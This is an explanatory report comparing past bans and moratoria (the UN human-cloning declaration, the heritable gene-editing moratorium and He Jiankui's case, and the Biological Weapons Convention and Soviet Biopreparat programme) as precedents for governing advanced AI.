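In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty that would ban only the cloning of children, since governments already agreed on that and could act quickly. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning cloned embryos for research. They argued that a narrower treaty would tacitly approve of creating embryos in order to destroy them. They also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on implantation alone, because once laboratories held cloned embryos, a doctor could implant one in private.

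Britain had just become the first country to explicitly license cloning for research, and it would not join a treaty that outlawed what its own law allowed. Belgium proposed a compromise in which states would jointly ban cloning to produce children and each decide for itself about cloning for research. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. A year later neither side had changed its position, so the delegates gave up on a treaty and agreed to write a non-binding declaration.

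The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that considers stem-cell research compatible with human dignity can read this as allowing it. Even so, Britain, India and South Korea voted against, and the treaty's two original sponsors split, with Germany in favour and France against.

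A treaty that banned only the cloning of children would very probably have found enough support. The states most opposed to cloning blocked it because they wanted to ban cloned embryos too. They reasonably worried about enforcement, because making the embryo is the first step towards both a stem-cell treatment and a baby. But by insisting on the wider ban, they ended up with no binding rule on either embryos or children.

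### The clones that never arrived

Around the start of 1998, a physicist named Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human before any legislature could stop him. "Cloning is inevitable," he wrote in WIRED that March. "If I don't do it, someone else will." The media scholar Dave Karpf reread WIRED's old issues in 2024 and found that the magazine had argued for years that human cloning was coming and that people should get used to it. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared bans on clones to racial discrimination. WIRED's February 2001 cover predicted that somebody would clone a human within twelve months. The article quoted the president of Infigen, an animal-cloning company, who had no doubt that someone was already doing it because it was "too easy".

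Three people said they were about to clone a human. In August 2001 the fertility specialists Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos appeared at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington with Brigitte Boisselier, a scientist from the Raelians, a religious movement built around UFOs. All three planned to start that year, according to Reason's *There'll Never Be Another You*. Antinori claimed in April 2002 that a woman was eight weeks pregnant with a clone, but he never produced a baby. That December Boisselier announced that her company, Clonaid, had delivered a cloned girl called Eve. A DNA test on the child and the woman she supposedly copied would have shown within days whether Eve was a clone. The journalist who had agreed to arrange a test never got access to the family, and he said the story might be a hoax. In January 2004 Zavos said he had implanted a cloned embryo in a woman,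 and a few weeks later he reported that she was not pregnant.

Probably none of them came close. Well-equipped laboratories could not yet reliably make a cloned human embryo, which is easier than bringing one to birth. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo, but he had faked his results. The first convincing case came in 2013, from Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon.

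Seed's prediction was wrong for at least a generation, and Karpf draws a lesson from it for AI. He argues that when executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI say human-level AI is coming whoever builds it, they shift the debate from whether to build it to when it will arrive, and avoid having to defend the goal. Karpf is right that such claims deserve suspicion, but the failure of Seed's prediction does not show that bans prevented human cloning.

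### Law, stigma, danger or demand

Until about 2018, the danger alone could explain why there were no human clones. A clinic that matched the Shanghai team's 2019 results would need thirteen surrogates for every live birth, and about two thirds of the pregnancies would fail. The children might also be ill. The New Atlantis cites a survey of the literature in which the typical study of cloned cattle found defects in 44 per cent of calves, though the figure for mice and pigs was usually 10 per cent or less. Would-be cloners replied that the pioneers of IVF had also failed many times before they succeeded. But Reason's article, which otherwise saw little wrong with cloning, pointed out that animal studies had shown extra birth defects from cloning but not from IVF.

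The argument that the law worked rests more on its keeping skilled scientists away than on punishment. WIRED published a story in which university biologists secretly clone a girl, and Karpf explains why real ones would not. The whole team would have to lie to its ethics board and falsify its annual reviews, and everyone involved would lose their careers if anyone found out. The people who volunteered to clone a human between 1998 and 2004 were outsiders with little to lose, and they lacked the skill. On this view, the rules did not have to stop every eccentric, as long as nobody competent joined them. Karpf also stresses that basic research is expensive, that private investors rarely pay for it, and that governments had declined to.

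But large parts of the world had no statute. Oregon is the most telling case, because it had no cloning law when Mitalipov's laboratory there became the first to make usable cloned human embryos. The only official barrier to trying to make a baby was an unenforced letter from the regulator. Mitalipov's group did not attempt it, but the group had its own reason for caution. It had earlier put 67 cloned monkey embryos into ten females, and the only fetus to develop a heartbeat miscarried after 81 days.

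Polls have found large and steady majorities against cloning children, and politicians who otherwise disagreed about embryos condemned it. This stigma may rest partly on the danger of the procedure. Some people were indignant about the first IVF baby, and most of them accepted IVF once the children proved healthy. Nobody knows whether disgust at cloning would persist if the procedure became safe.

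It is harder to tell whether demand was weak, because the law and the danger would both have deterred people who wanted a clone. Reason expected the customers to be infertile couples who had no other way to have a genetically related child, a small group that also has alternatives. If both members of a couple carry the gene for Tay-Sachs, a fatal childhood disease, each child they conceive has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. A clone of either parent would be a healthy carrier, but the couple could also avoid the disease by using a donor who lacks the gene or by testing embryos before implantation. People do pay for copies of animals. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* describes how conservationists sent frozen cells to ViaGen Pets & Equine, a Texas company that clones animals commercially. Some grieving parents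 might want the same for a child. Still, no industry lost much when governments banned human reproductive cloning, whereas a halt to AI would cost companies a great deal.

These explanations are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. A ban discourages experiments that might make cloning safer, and the remaining danger sustains the stigma, which puts off customers. But the ban covered only the creation of cloned children, so research on animals continued. The US National Institutes of Health awarded more than three dozen grants for cloning-related research on other primates between 1991 and 2004, and the Shanghai team wanted genetically identical monkeys for medical experiments. Research that was not aimed at cloning humans has therefore been reducing the danger.

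In 2018, a Chinese scientist broke rules similar to those against cloning, but he made gene-edited babies rather than clones. Editing an embryo was by then much easier than cloning. This suggests that technical difficulty prevented much of the cloning that people think laws prevented. Records of attempts would be better evidence of the laws' effect. If regulators had refused applications from clinics, or prosecutors had caught doctors trying to clone, that would show a demand that the law held back. Almost the only evidence of such demand is the public claims that a handful of people made between 1998 and 2004.

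The lack of a confirmed clone also does not prove that none exists. A cloned child would look like any other, and the family would have good reason to keep the cloning secret. Genealogical DNA tests might still reveal it, because the child and the donor would match as identical twins despite being decades apart in age.

The monkey experiments make a better test of the bans possible. If the placenta method, or something like it, brought cloning close to the success rate of ordinary IVF, danger alone could no longer explain the absence of human clones. If clones then appeared mainly in places without a statute, that would be good evidence that the laws had been holding cloning back. If they appeared nowhere, stigma or lack of interest would be the more likely reason. But one healthy rhesus monkey is far from showing that success rate, and the method that produced him uses up a normal embryo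 for every cloned one, which many opponents of cloning would find even worse.

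## Has the moratorium on heritable gene editing held?

Many countries ban heritable gene editing, just as they ban cloning. Scientists have also urged one another not to make edited babies until it is safe, following the model of a pause in genetic experiments that biologists observed in 1974 and 1975. In 2018 one scientist made edited babies despite these appeals.

### The pause that became a rulebook

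In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was making recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some of it contained tumour genes from a virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is common in laboratories and also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he stopped. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put an antibiotic-resistance gene into *E. coli*, and biologists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to act, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

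The academy turned to Berg, and in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), he, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

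Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that the pause was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. The claim is still plausible because the pause was easy to keep, since it covered a few experiments and everyone knew that a meeting would soon review it. WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* quotes Capron, who attended the meeting and remembers that his colleagues "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

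About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, set out four grades of risk. The lowest required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench, while the highest required a laboratory with air locks, exit showers and treated exhaust air. Scientists doing the riskier work also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to multiply if they escaped. A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying genes from the most dangerous germs.

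The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the grades into detailed guidelines in July 1976. For one class of experiment, scientists had to use a strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law, but the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines. The NIH had written the guidelines so that it could amend them, and within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal.

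Critics think scientists have drawn the wrong lesson from this. An essay for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary argues that the conference put scientists in charge of governing their own work and eventually led to public distrust. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable gene editing, excerpted the essay.

Asilomar is also hard to copy for a practical reason. *Trust in Science*, a paper comparing it with the ban on heritable editing, describes the biologists' problem of learning whether an experiment was dangerous without running it. They solved it with containment. Containment works for edited embryos only as long as they stay in a dish. Eventually, the only way to find out whether an edited embryo grows into a healthy adult is to let one do so, and nobody can keep that adult in a laboratory or forbid them to have children.

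### What can go wrong in an embryo

Doctors already edit patients' genes. In 2023 American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's own blood-forming cells. Any harm from a mistake is almost certainly limited to the patient. But an edit to a newly fertilised egg can reach every cell of the future body, including the eggs or sperm, so mistakes can pass to later generations.

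The usual tool is CRISPR-Cas9. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, where the enzyme cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the break. Sometimes it loses or adds a few letters, which can disable the gene, and sometimes it copies in a corrected sequence that the scientist has supplied. The enzyme may also cut a similar sequence elsewhere. This off-target change could, for example, damage a gene that protects against cancer. A 2020 study in *Cell* found that even a cut in the right place could make an embryo lose an entire chromosome (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*).

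Another problem is mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry the edit and others don't. It happens when the embryo starts dividing before the enzyme has finished editing. Clinics test an embryo by removing a few cells, which in a mosaic embryo may differ from the rest. *Human germline editing* describes a 2016 experiment in which researchers tried to give embryos a natural variant of the gene CCR5 that protects against HIV. The embryos had an extra set of chromosomes and could not have grown into healthy babies. The researchers found no unwanted changes at the 28 sites they checked, but the method rarely inserted the variant, and the edited embryos were mosaics.

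Parents who carry a disease gene can usually use embryo testing, which is safer than heritable editing. This alternative and the risks of editing were both arguments against heritable editing in the debate that followed.

### He Jiankui

A Chinese team published the first experiments on editing human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not develop into babies. That December the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. They supported laboratory research in the meantime.

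Many other groups issued statements over the next three years, and *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* found that most opposed heritable editing at the time. Scientists who agreed that it was too soon still disagreed about whether it would ever be right. A committee of the US National Academies was more open to it than most, suggesting in 2017 that it might eventually be justified for some serious diseases.

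On 25 November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, an associate professor at a university in Shenzhen, had made gene-edited babies. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable the CCR5 gene in their embryos so that the children would resist the virus. Twin girls had already been born. The edit was not needed to protect them from their father's infection, because clinics can wash HIV out of sperm. It also did not reproduce the natural protective variant, so nobody could be sure that the girls were resistant. Wang and Yang (2019) wrote in *Gene-edited babies* that his presentation at the summit revealed a troubling lack of basic medical ethics and of the necessary understanding of genetics.

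China's health ministry had prohibited editing embryos for reproduction since 2003, according to a CBS News report in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. Sixth Tone reported that the court later found the researchers had used forgery and concealment, so the doctors did not know the embryos they implanted had been edited. Two women became pregnant and had three babies. The rule depended on clinics noticing violations, and these doctors had no reason to suspect one.

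A court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice on 30 December 2019. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three sentenced in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two colleagues received lighter sentences, one of them suspended. MIT Technology Review reported that He Jiankui would be barred from reproductive medicine for life.

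The charge could have applied to anyone who treated patients without a licence. Implanting an edited human embryo became a specific crime in China only afterwards, when an amendment to its criminal law took effect in March 2021. The amendment also covers cloned human embryos and implantation in animals, and the most serious cases carry up to seven years in prison.

### Scientists disagree about the next step

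The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment but did not call for a longer halt. They wrote that clinical trials were still too risky, but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials", as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* records. Critics found this an odd response to a scandal because it treated edited babies as something to prepare for.

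In March 2019 CRISPR specialists from seven countries, including Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They wanted governments to pledge that, for a fixed period of perhaps five years, they would not allow anyone to use edited eggs, sperm or embryos to make a child. The proposal did not cover laboratory research, and after the period ended each country could decide for itself. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, strongly supported it. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that stem cell scientists were divided.

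Governments never jointly adopted the plan. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework in 2021 that recommended measures including a registry of trials and a confidential way to report misconduct. The WHO was supposed to review progress after three years, but had published no assessment by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

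### The law in most countries

National rules are more common than the debate among scientists suggests. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had some relevant policy. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* shows that policies on making a gene-edited child differ sharply from policies on laboratory work with embryos.

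| Position of the 96 countries | Editing to make a child | Editing in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No specific policy | 18 | 56 |

Two of the four researchers worked for the center, which had an interest in showing that the bans were widespread, but they published the documents behind each classification so that others could check them. A more serious limitation is that the survey included guidelines and codes as well as laws, so "prohibited" does not always mean that anyone could go to prison. Katie Hunt of CNN writes in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026) that the law in 70 countries treats the procedure as too dangerous. Her figure matches the survey's count of outright prohibitions, so it is probably not newer.

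Some of the rules are strong. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on biomedicine binds 29 states and forbids any intervention that aims to change the genes of a person's descendants. Supporters of editing have called the convention outdated, but a long re-examination upheld it, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) reports.

The United States has no permanent law against making edited babies. Instead, Congress stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from reviewing trials through a clause, known as a rider, that it attaches each year to the law funding the agency. Normally, a company that wants to test a new treatment on people applies to the FDA and may begin thirty days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification, and treats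 it as never received. The thirty days therefore never start, so no trial can lawfully begin.

The rider is effective but fragile, because it expires with each funding law and Congress has to keep renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later. The rider also stops the FDA from considering what evidence of safety would be good enough. It doesn't apply to laboratory work, but a separate rider bars federal money for research that destroys embryos. That leaves the field to private funders, and several have now entered it.

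### The companies

On 27 May 2025 three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable gene editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Bruce Levine, a former president of the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, one of the three, said that scientists lack the tools to make heritable editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The groups also proposed to deny funding and academic rewards to anyone who does such work without approval, and to restrict access to the equipment and materials. BioNews noted that the call is meant to guide national legislatures.

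These organisations know the technology well, but they also have a stake in the outcome. Their members sell or develop treatments for patients who are already born, and embryo editing could one day compete with those treatments. A scandal could also damage their whole field, and the groups openly gave this as one reason for the moratorium. In November 2025, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call for a moratorium, citing news of commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal.

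One of those efforts was Bootstrap Bio, a California company that was about eighteen months old when it was seeking investors in June 2025. Its technology is meant to eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). That same month, about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss editing embryos, partly to make people smarter and stronger. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that the venue is a home base for the rationalists, a community particularly interested in the dangers of AI.

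Preventive, a better-funded company based in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2025). The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, argues that correcting a few cells in an embryo is far easier than repairing an adult who is already ill. In 2024 he estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies routinely cost millions per patient.

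Harrington says Preventive won't try to produce a baby until its research shows editing is safe. But the company has looked at other jurisdictions because American law blocks trials, according to Business Standard (2025), which drew on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Katherine Long, a reporter who investigated the company, told KQED that its executives had privately said they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease. Harrington says that is inaccurate.

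Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which planned to test editing on monkeys or other primates in early 2026. The company closed in March because of what she called "co-founder conflict", and she started Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin's laboratory, where scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases to find out which editing tools correct the mutations. Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to drop the rider.

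One of the couples, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, shows why some people want this. Nicole carries a mutation that causes bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. On average, half of their embryos should not carry the mutation, so embryo testing ought to work for them. But after repeated rounds of IVF they had only one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. The societies' claim that there is no compelling medical need is true of most carriers, but harder to defend to a couple like the Ezras. They have since invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos.

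Few scientists think the companies are close to helping such couples. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that Origin was "giving people false hope" and might make a mistake that set the field back. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, suspects the companies' real business is improving babies rather than curing disease. Tie denies this and says she only wants to help people have healthy children.

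### What one breach did to the norm

No gene-edited child is known to have been born since the three in China. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he also wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. This suggests that the moratorium has held since its one known breach. The evidence is limited, though, because nobody was looking for the first breach, and another could also go unnoticed. He Jiankui kept his work quiet during the pregnancies even though he wanted scientists to know about it afterwards. A clinic that wanted paying customers rather than fame would have strong reason to stay silent.

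The breach seems to have made people more cautious at first. China made it a crime to break what had been a ministry rule. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* (2022) describes the scandal as a major cause of the hesitancy about heritable editing. Later companies could also distance themselves from He Jiankui. Tie, who was personally involved with him after he left prison, told NPR that he has no part in Origin, and she promises independent oversight. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui has resumed gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government.

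The norm that survives in the companies' promises is that nobody should make an edited baby until it is safe. The companies condemn or avoid the man who made edited babies, but they do not accept that doing so is wrong in itself. Tie goes further and says that if editing can be proven safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it. The organisers of the 2015 summit had also required broad agreement in society, which the companies say much less about.

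The 2018 breach therefore seems unlikely to have caused the present strain. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that for six years he saw no sign that anyone wanted to move the work towards clinical use, and then several companies appeared in 2025. If they were simply following He Jiankui after he broke a taboo, they should have appeared sooner. Better tools and willing investors fit the timing more closely.

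The tools have improved. Base editing, a newer form of CRISPR, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Hurt reports that a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University, who also led the 2020 study of lost chromosomes, used it on early human embryos and announced the results in June 2026. The researchers delivered the editor as a ready-made protein because the messenger RNA they had used before harmed the embryos. They detected no chromosomal damage, and the embryos survived much better. In their preprint, they still called clinical use "premature". Chemical & Engineering News, in a headline listed by ISCT, reported that base editing "fixes some mutations and creates others".

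Opinion among scientists is moving as well. Amander Clark, a reproduction researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the new research, told Katie Hunt that six years ago she thought editing embryos was "a non-starter". She now thinks it might one day treat disease in IVF embryos. A moratorium based on safety is supposed to respond to such progress, so it weakens as the technology improves. Its supporters can then find another reason to object or argue about how safe is safe enough. The ten-year proposal postpones that argument by fixing a date, but society may still not agree by then.

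The norm survived the births in China partly because the harm was confined to one experiment and a court could punish the people responsible, which might not be true of a breach involving superintelligence. Other countries also had no reason to race China to make more edited babies. Clinics selling gene editing to parents anxious to have healthy children would be harder to contain. R. Alta Charo, an emeritus professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which patients travel to wherever the rules are loosest. In the 2020 survey, 28 of the 106 countries had no policy on making edited children, so a clinic might be able to open there without breaking any specific ban.

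## What did the Biological Weapons Convention achieve without inspections?

The BWC came too late to be a preemptive ban. When it opened for signature in April 1972, the United States had already developed and mass-produced germ weapons and begun to destroy them. The Soviet Union then secretly broke the treaty for about twenty years.

### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The US Army started its biological weapons programme at Camp Detrick, Maryland, during the Second World War because it feared that its enemies had such programmes too. By the 1960s it also had a factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and could choose among anthrax, which would kill soldiers, Q fever, which would usually put them in bed for a week or two, and fungi, which would ruin wheat and rice. In 1950 the Navy sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria over San Francisco to see how far a cloud would drift. The Army exposed volunteers,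 most of them Seventh-day Adventists who refused to carry weapons, to diseases that antibiotics could cure. In the Pacific it released live germs from aircraft upwind of barges loaded with caged monkeys.

Few Americans knew about this. The public objected mainly to chemical weapons, especially after thousands of sheep died near an Army nerve gas test in Utah in March 1968. People also objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Congress began asking questions, and in 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one that May.

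On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things make, after officials had argued for weeks about whether these counted as germs or chemicals.

In public, Nixon spoke of epidemics that nobody could control. Inside the government, officials talked more about whether the weapons were useful. Germs take days to cause illness, and wind and sunlight can ruin an attack, so a commander could not plan a battle around them. Nixon also did not think he needed them for deterrence. According to the memoir of his speechwriter William Safire, he said "we'll never use the damn germs" and that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services,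 wanted to keep the option open, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird did not back them.

The other argument came mainly from scientists, among them Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger and sent him papers. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, which suits the countries that can afford them. Germ weapons might one day let a poor country kill as many people as a nuclear bomb would, and American research would show it how. The United States therefore had little to gain from perfecting a cheap substitute for its nuclear weapons and much to lose if others copied it.

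These two arguments are compatible because a weapon that is of little use to one user may be useful to another. The Pacific trials had suggested that one aircraft could infect people over a very large area. That is little help to a general who needs to capture a position quickly, but it might be enough for a government that wants to threaten a city. The United States could easily give up weapons its military valued little, and it had reason to want the same of others, who might find them more useful. Nixon also gained politically, because he could announce a popular act of disarmament while keeping his chemical arsenal and continuing to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

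In 1968, Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which armies were less willing to give up. The Soviet Union insisted on treating the two together until March 1971. Once it agreed to separate them, negotiators finished the text within months. The treaty took effect in March 1975.

### A ban on purposes

Under Article I of the BWC, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins if the kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease. The article does not list forbidden germs. A second clause bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

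Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, whether a biological agent is lawful depends on what its owner wants it for. A party may keep small stocks of botulinum toxin, for example, because doctors inject tiny amounts to relax muscles and researchers need it to develop antidotes. The same bacterium growing in the same fermenter can therefore be lawful in one country and a breach in another. Quantity is one of the best clues to the owner's purpose, since no hospital needs barrels of the toxin.

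A list of banned germs would have hindered scientists making vaccines against the listed diseases, and a weapons designer could have chosen a germ that was not on it. It would also have dated quickly, since Cohen and Boyer first moved genes into *E. coli* a year after the treaty opened for signature. Article I's words "whatever their origin or method of production" also cover a microbe built from synthetic DNA. In August 2026 the Brazilian diplomat who chairs the talks on strengthening the BWC pointed to reports of viruses designed with AI and unknown in nature. Anyone who made such a virus as a weapon would breach Article I as it stands. Germany's cloning law is worded broadly in the same way.

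The drawback is that somebody has to judge a project's purpose. Article I permits protective work, so a government that wants to protect its troops has an excuse to make the thing it fears. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do it. American officials considered both projects defensive and lawful, but they would probably have objected if Iran had done the same.

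The US State Department (2025) said in its annual arms control report that it finds it hard to tell Iran's permitted medical and defensive work from work the treaty would forbid. According to the department, Iran keeps enough flexibility in its legitimate research to make lethal agents if its leaders asked for them, though the department does not know whether they have. A country in that position may have no weapons and no firm plan to build any. Article I was written with stockpiles in mind, and it is much less clear how it applies to a capability that a state could turn to war within months.

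In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe the long experience of separating permitted from prohibited dual-use work as a useful precedent for AI.

### How a party can complain

The BWC has no inspectors, and no party has to let anyone into its laboratories. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) calls this gap in enforcement fatal. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V. Under Article VI it can complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a Council resolution, so none of them has much to fear from a complaint.

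Only Russia has used Article VI. In 2022, during its invasion of Ukraine, it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, but produced no convincing evidence. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members of the Security Council abstained. Nobody used the procedure during the Cold War, although there was a real and enormous breach.

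In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody checks the reports, and states face no penalty for not sending one. North Korea sent one in 1990, saying it had nothing to report, and has sent none since.

Negotiators accepted such weak arrangements partly because the Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections on its territory. Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that powerful countries also thought germ weapons less effective than their other weapons, so monitoring compliance was less essential. The later treaty on chemical weapons does provide for monitoring, which he attributes to armies rating gas more highly. The United States had already decided to give up germ weapons whatever other countries did, so a Soviet violation would leave it no worse off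 than it had already accepted.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the BWC, and Moscow is one of the three capitals that hold its official documents. But in the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapon possible. They set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The military had worked on germ weapons for decades, and the programme grew much larger just as the government was promising to abolish it.

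Most of what outsiders know about the size of the Soviet program comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who left for the United States in 1992. By his account, the program employed about 60,000 people at its height, and the army had hundreds of tonnes of anthrax and smaller stocks of plague and smallpox. He had earlier run a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which he said could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime emergency. Soviet scientists also bred antibiotic-resistant strains of dangerous bacteria. Other defectors and Western visitors confirmed the general picture, but specialists dispute some of Alibek's claims, particularly about the most exotic engineered viruses, and no outsider ever counted the stocks.

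Alibek says that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating as well. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured the old American sites, including Pine Bluff, and found that they had stopped making weapons long before. This helped to persuade him to resign. His account is self-serving in places, but it suggests that without inspections, countries that complied had no good way to prove it, and the people running the Soviet programme could go on telling themselves that they were only matching the Americans.

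The programme's worst known accident happened in April 1979 in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Dozens of people caught anthrax and at least 66 died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation in March 1980, during the BWC's first review conference in Geneva. Western scientists disagreed about the contaminated meat explanation, and Meselson was among those who found it plausible.

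Meselson changed his mind when he could investigate in person. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson's team then visited the city. They found that on Monday 2 April 1979 nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team published its findings on the outbreak in *Science* in 1994 and estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused it. It took fifteen years and the fall of the Soviet government to establish why dozens of people had died in a large city.

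Western governments learned of Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites and lied to them, but the visitors still left convinced they had seen a weapons programme. Yeltsin confirmed its existence in April 1992 and ordered it closed. That September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow mutual visits, but it never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed within a few years.

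### The failed inspection protocol

Iraq's program also showed how hard biological weapons are to uncover, even with inspections. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, as a condition of the ceasefire after the Gulf War, so its germ weapons of the 1980s were not strictly a breach. UN inspectors had powers that no state has ever accepted voluntarily and could go almost anywhere in the country, but they still needed until 1995 to get Iraq to admit that it had made such weapons. One of their best clues came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed.

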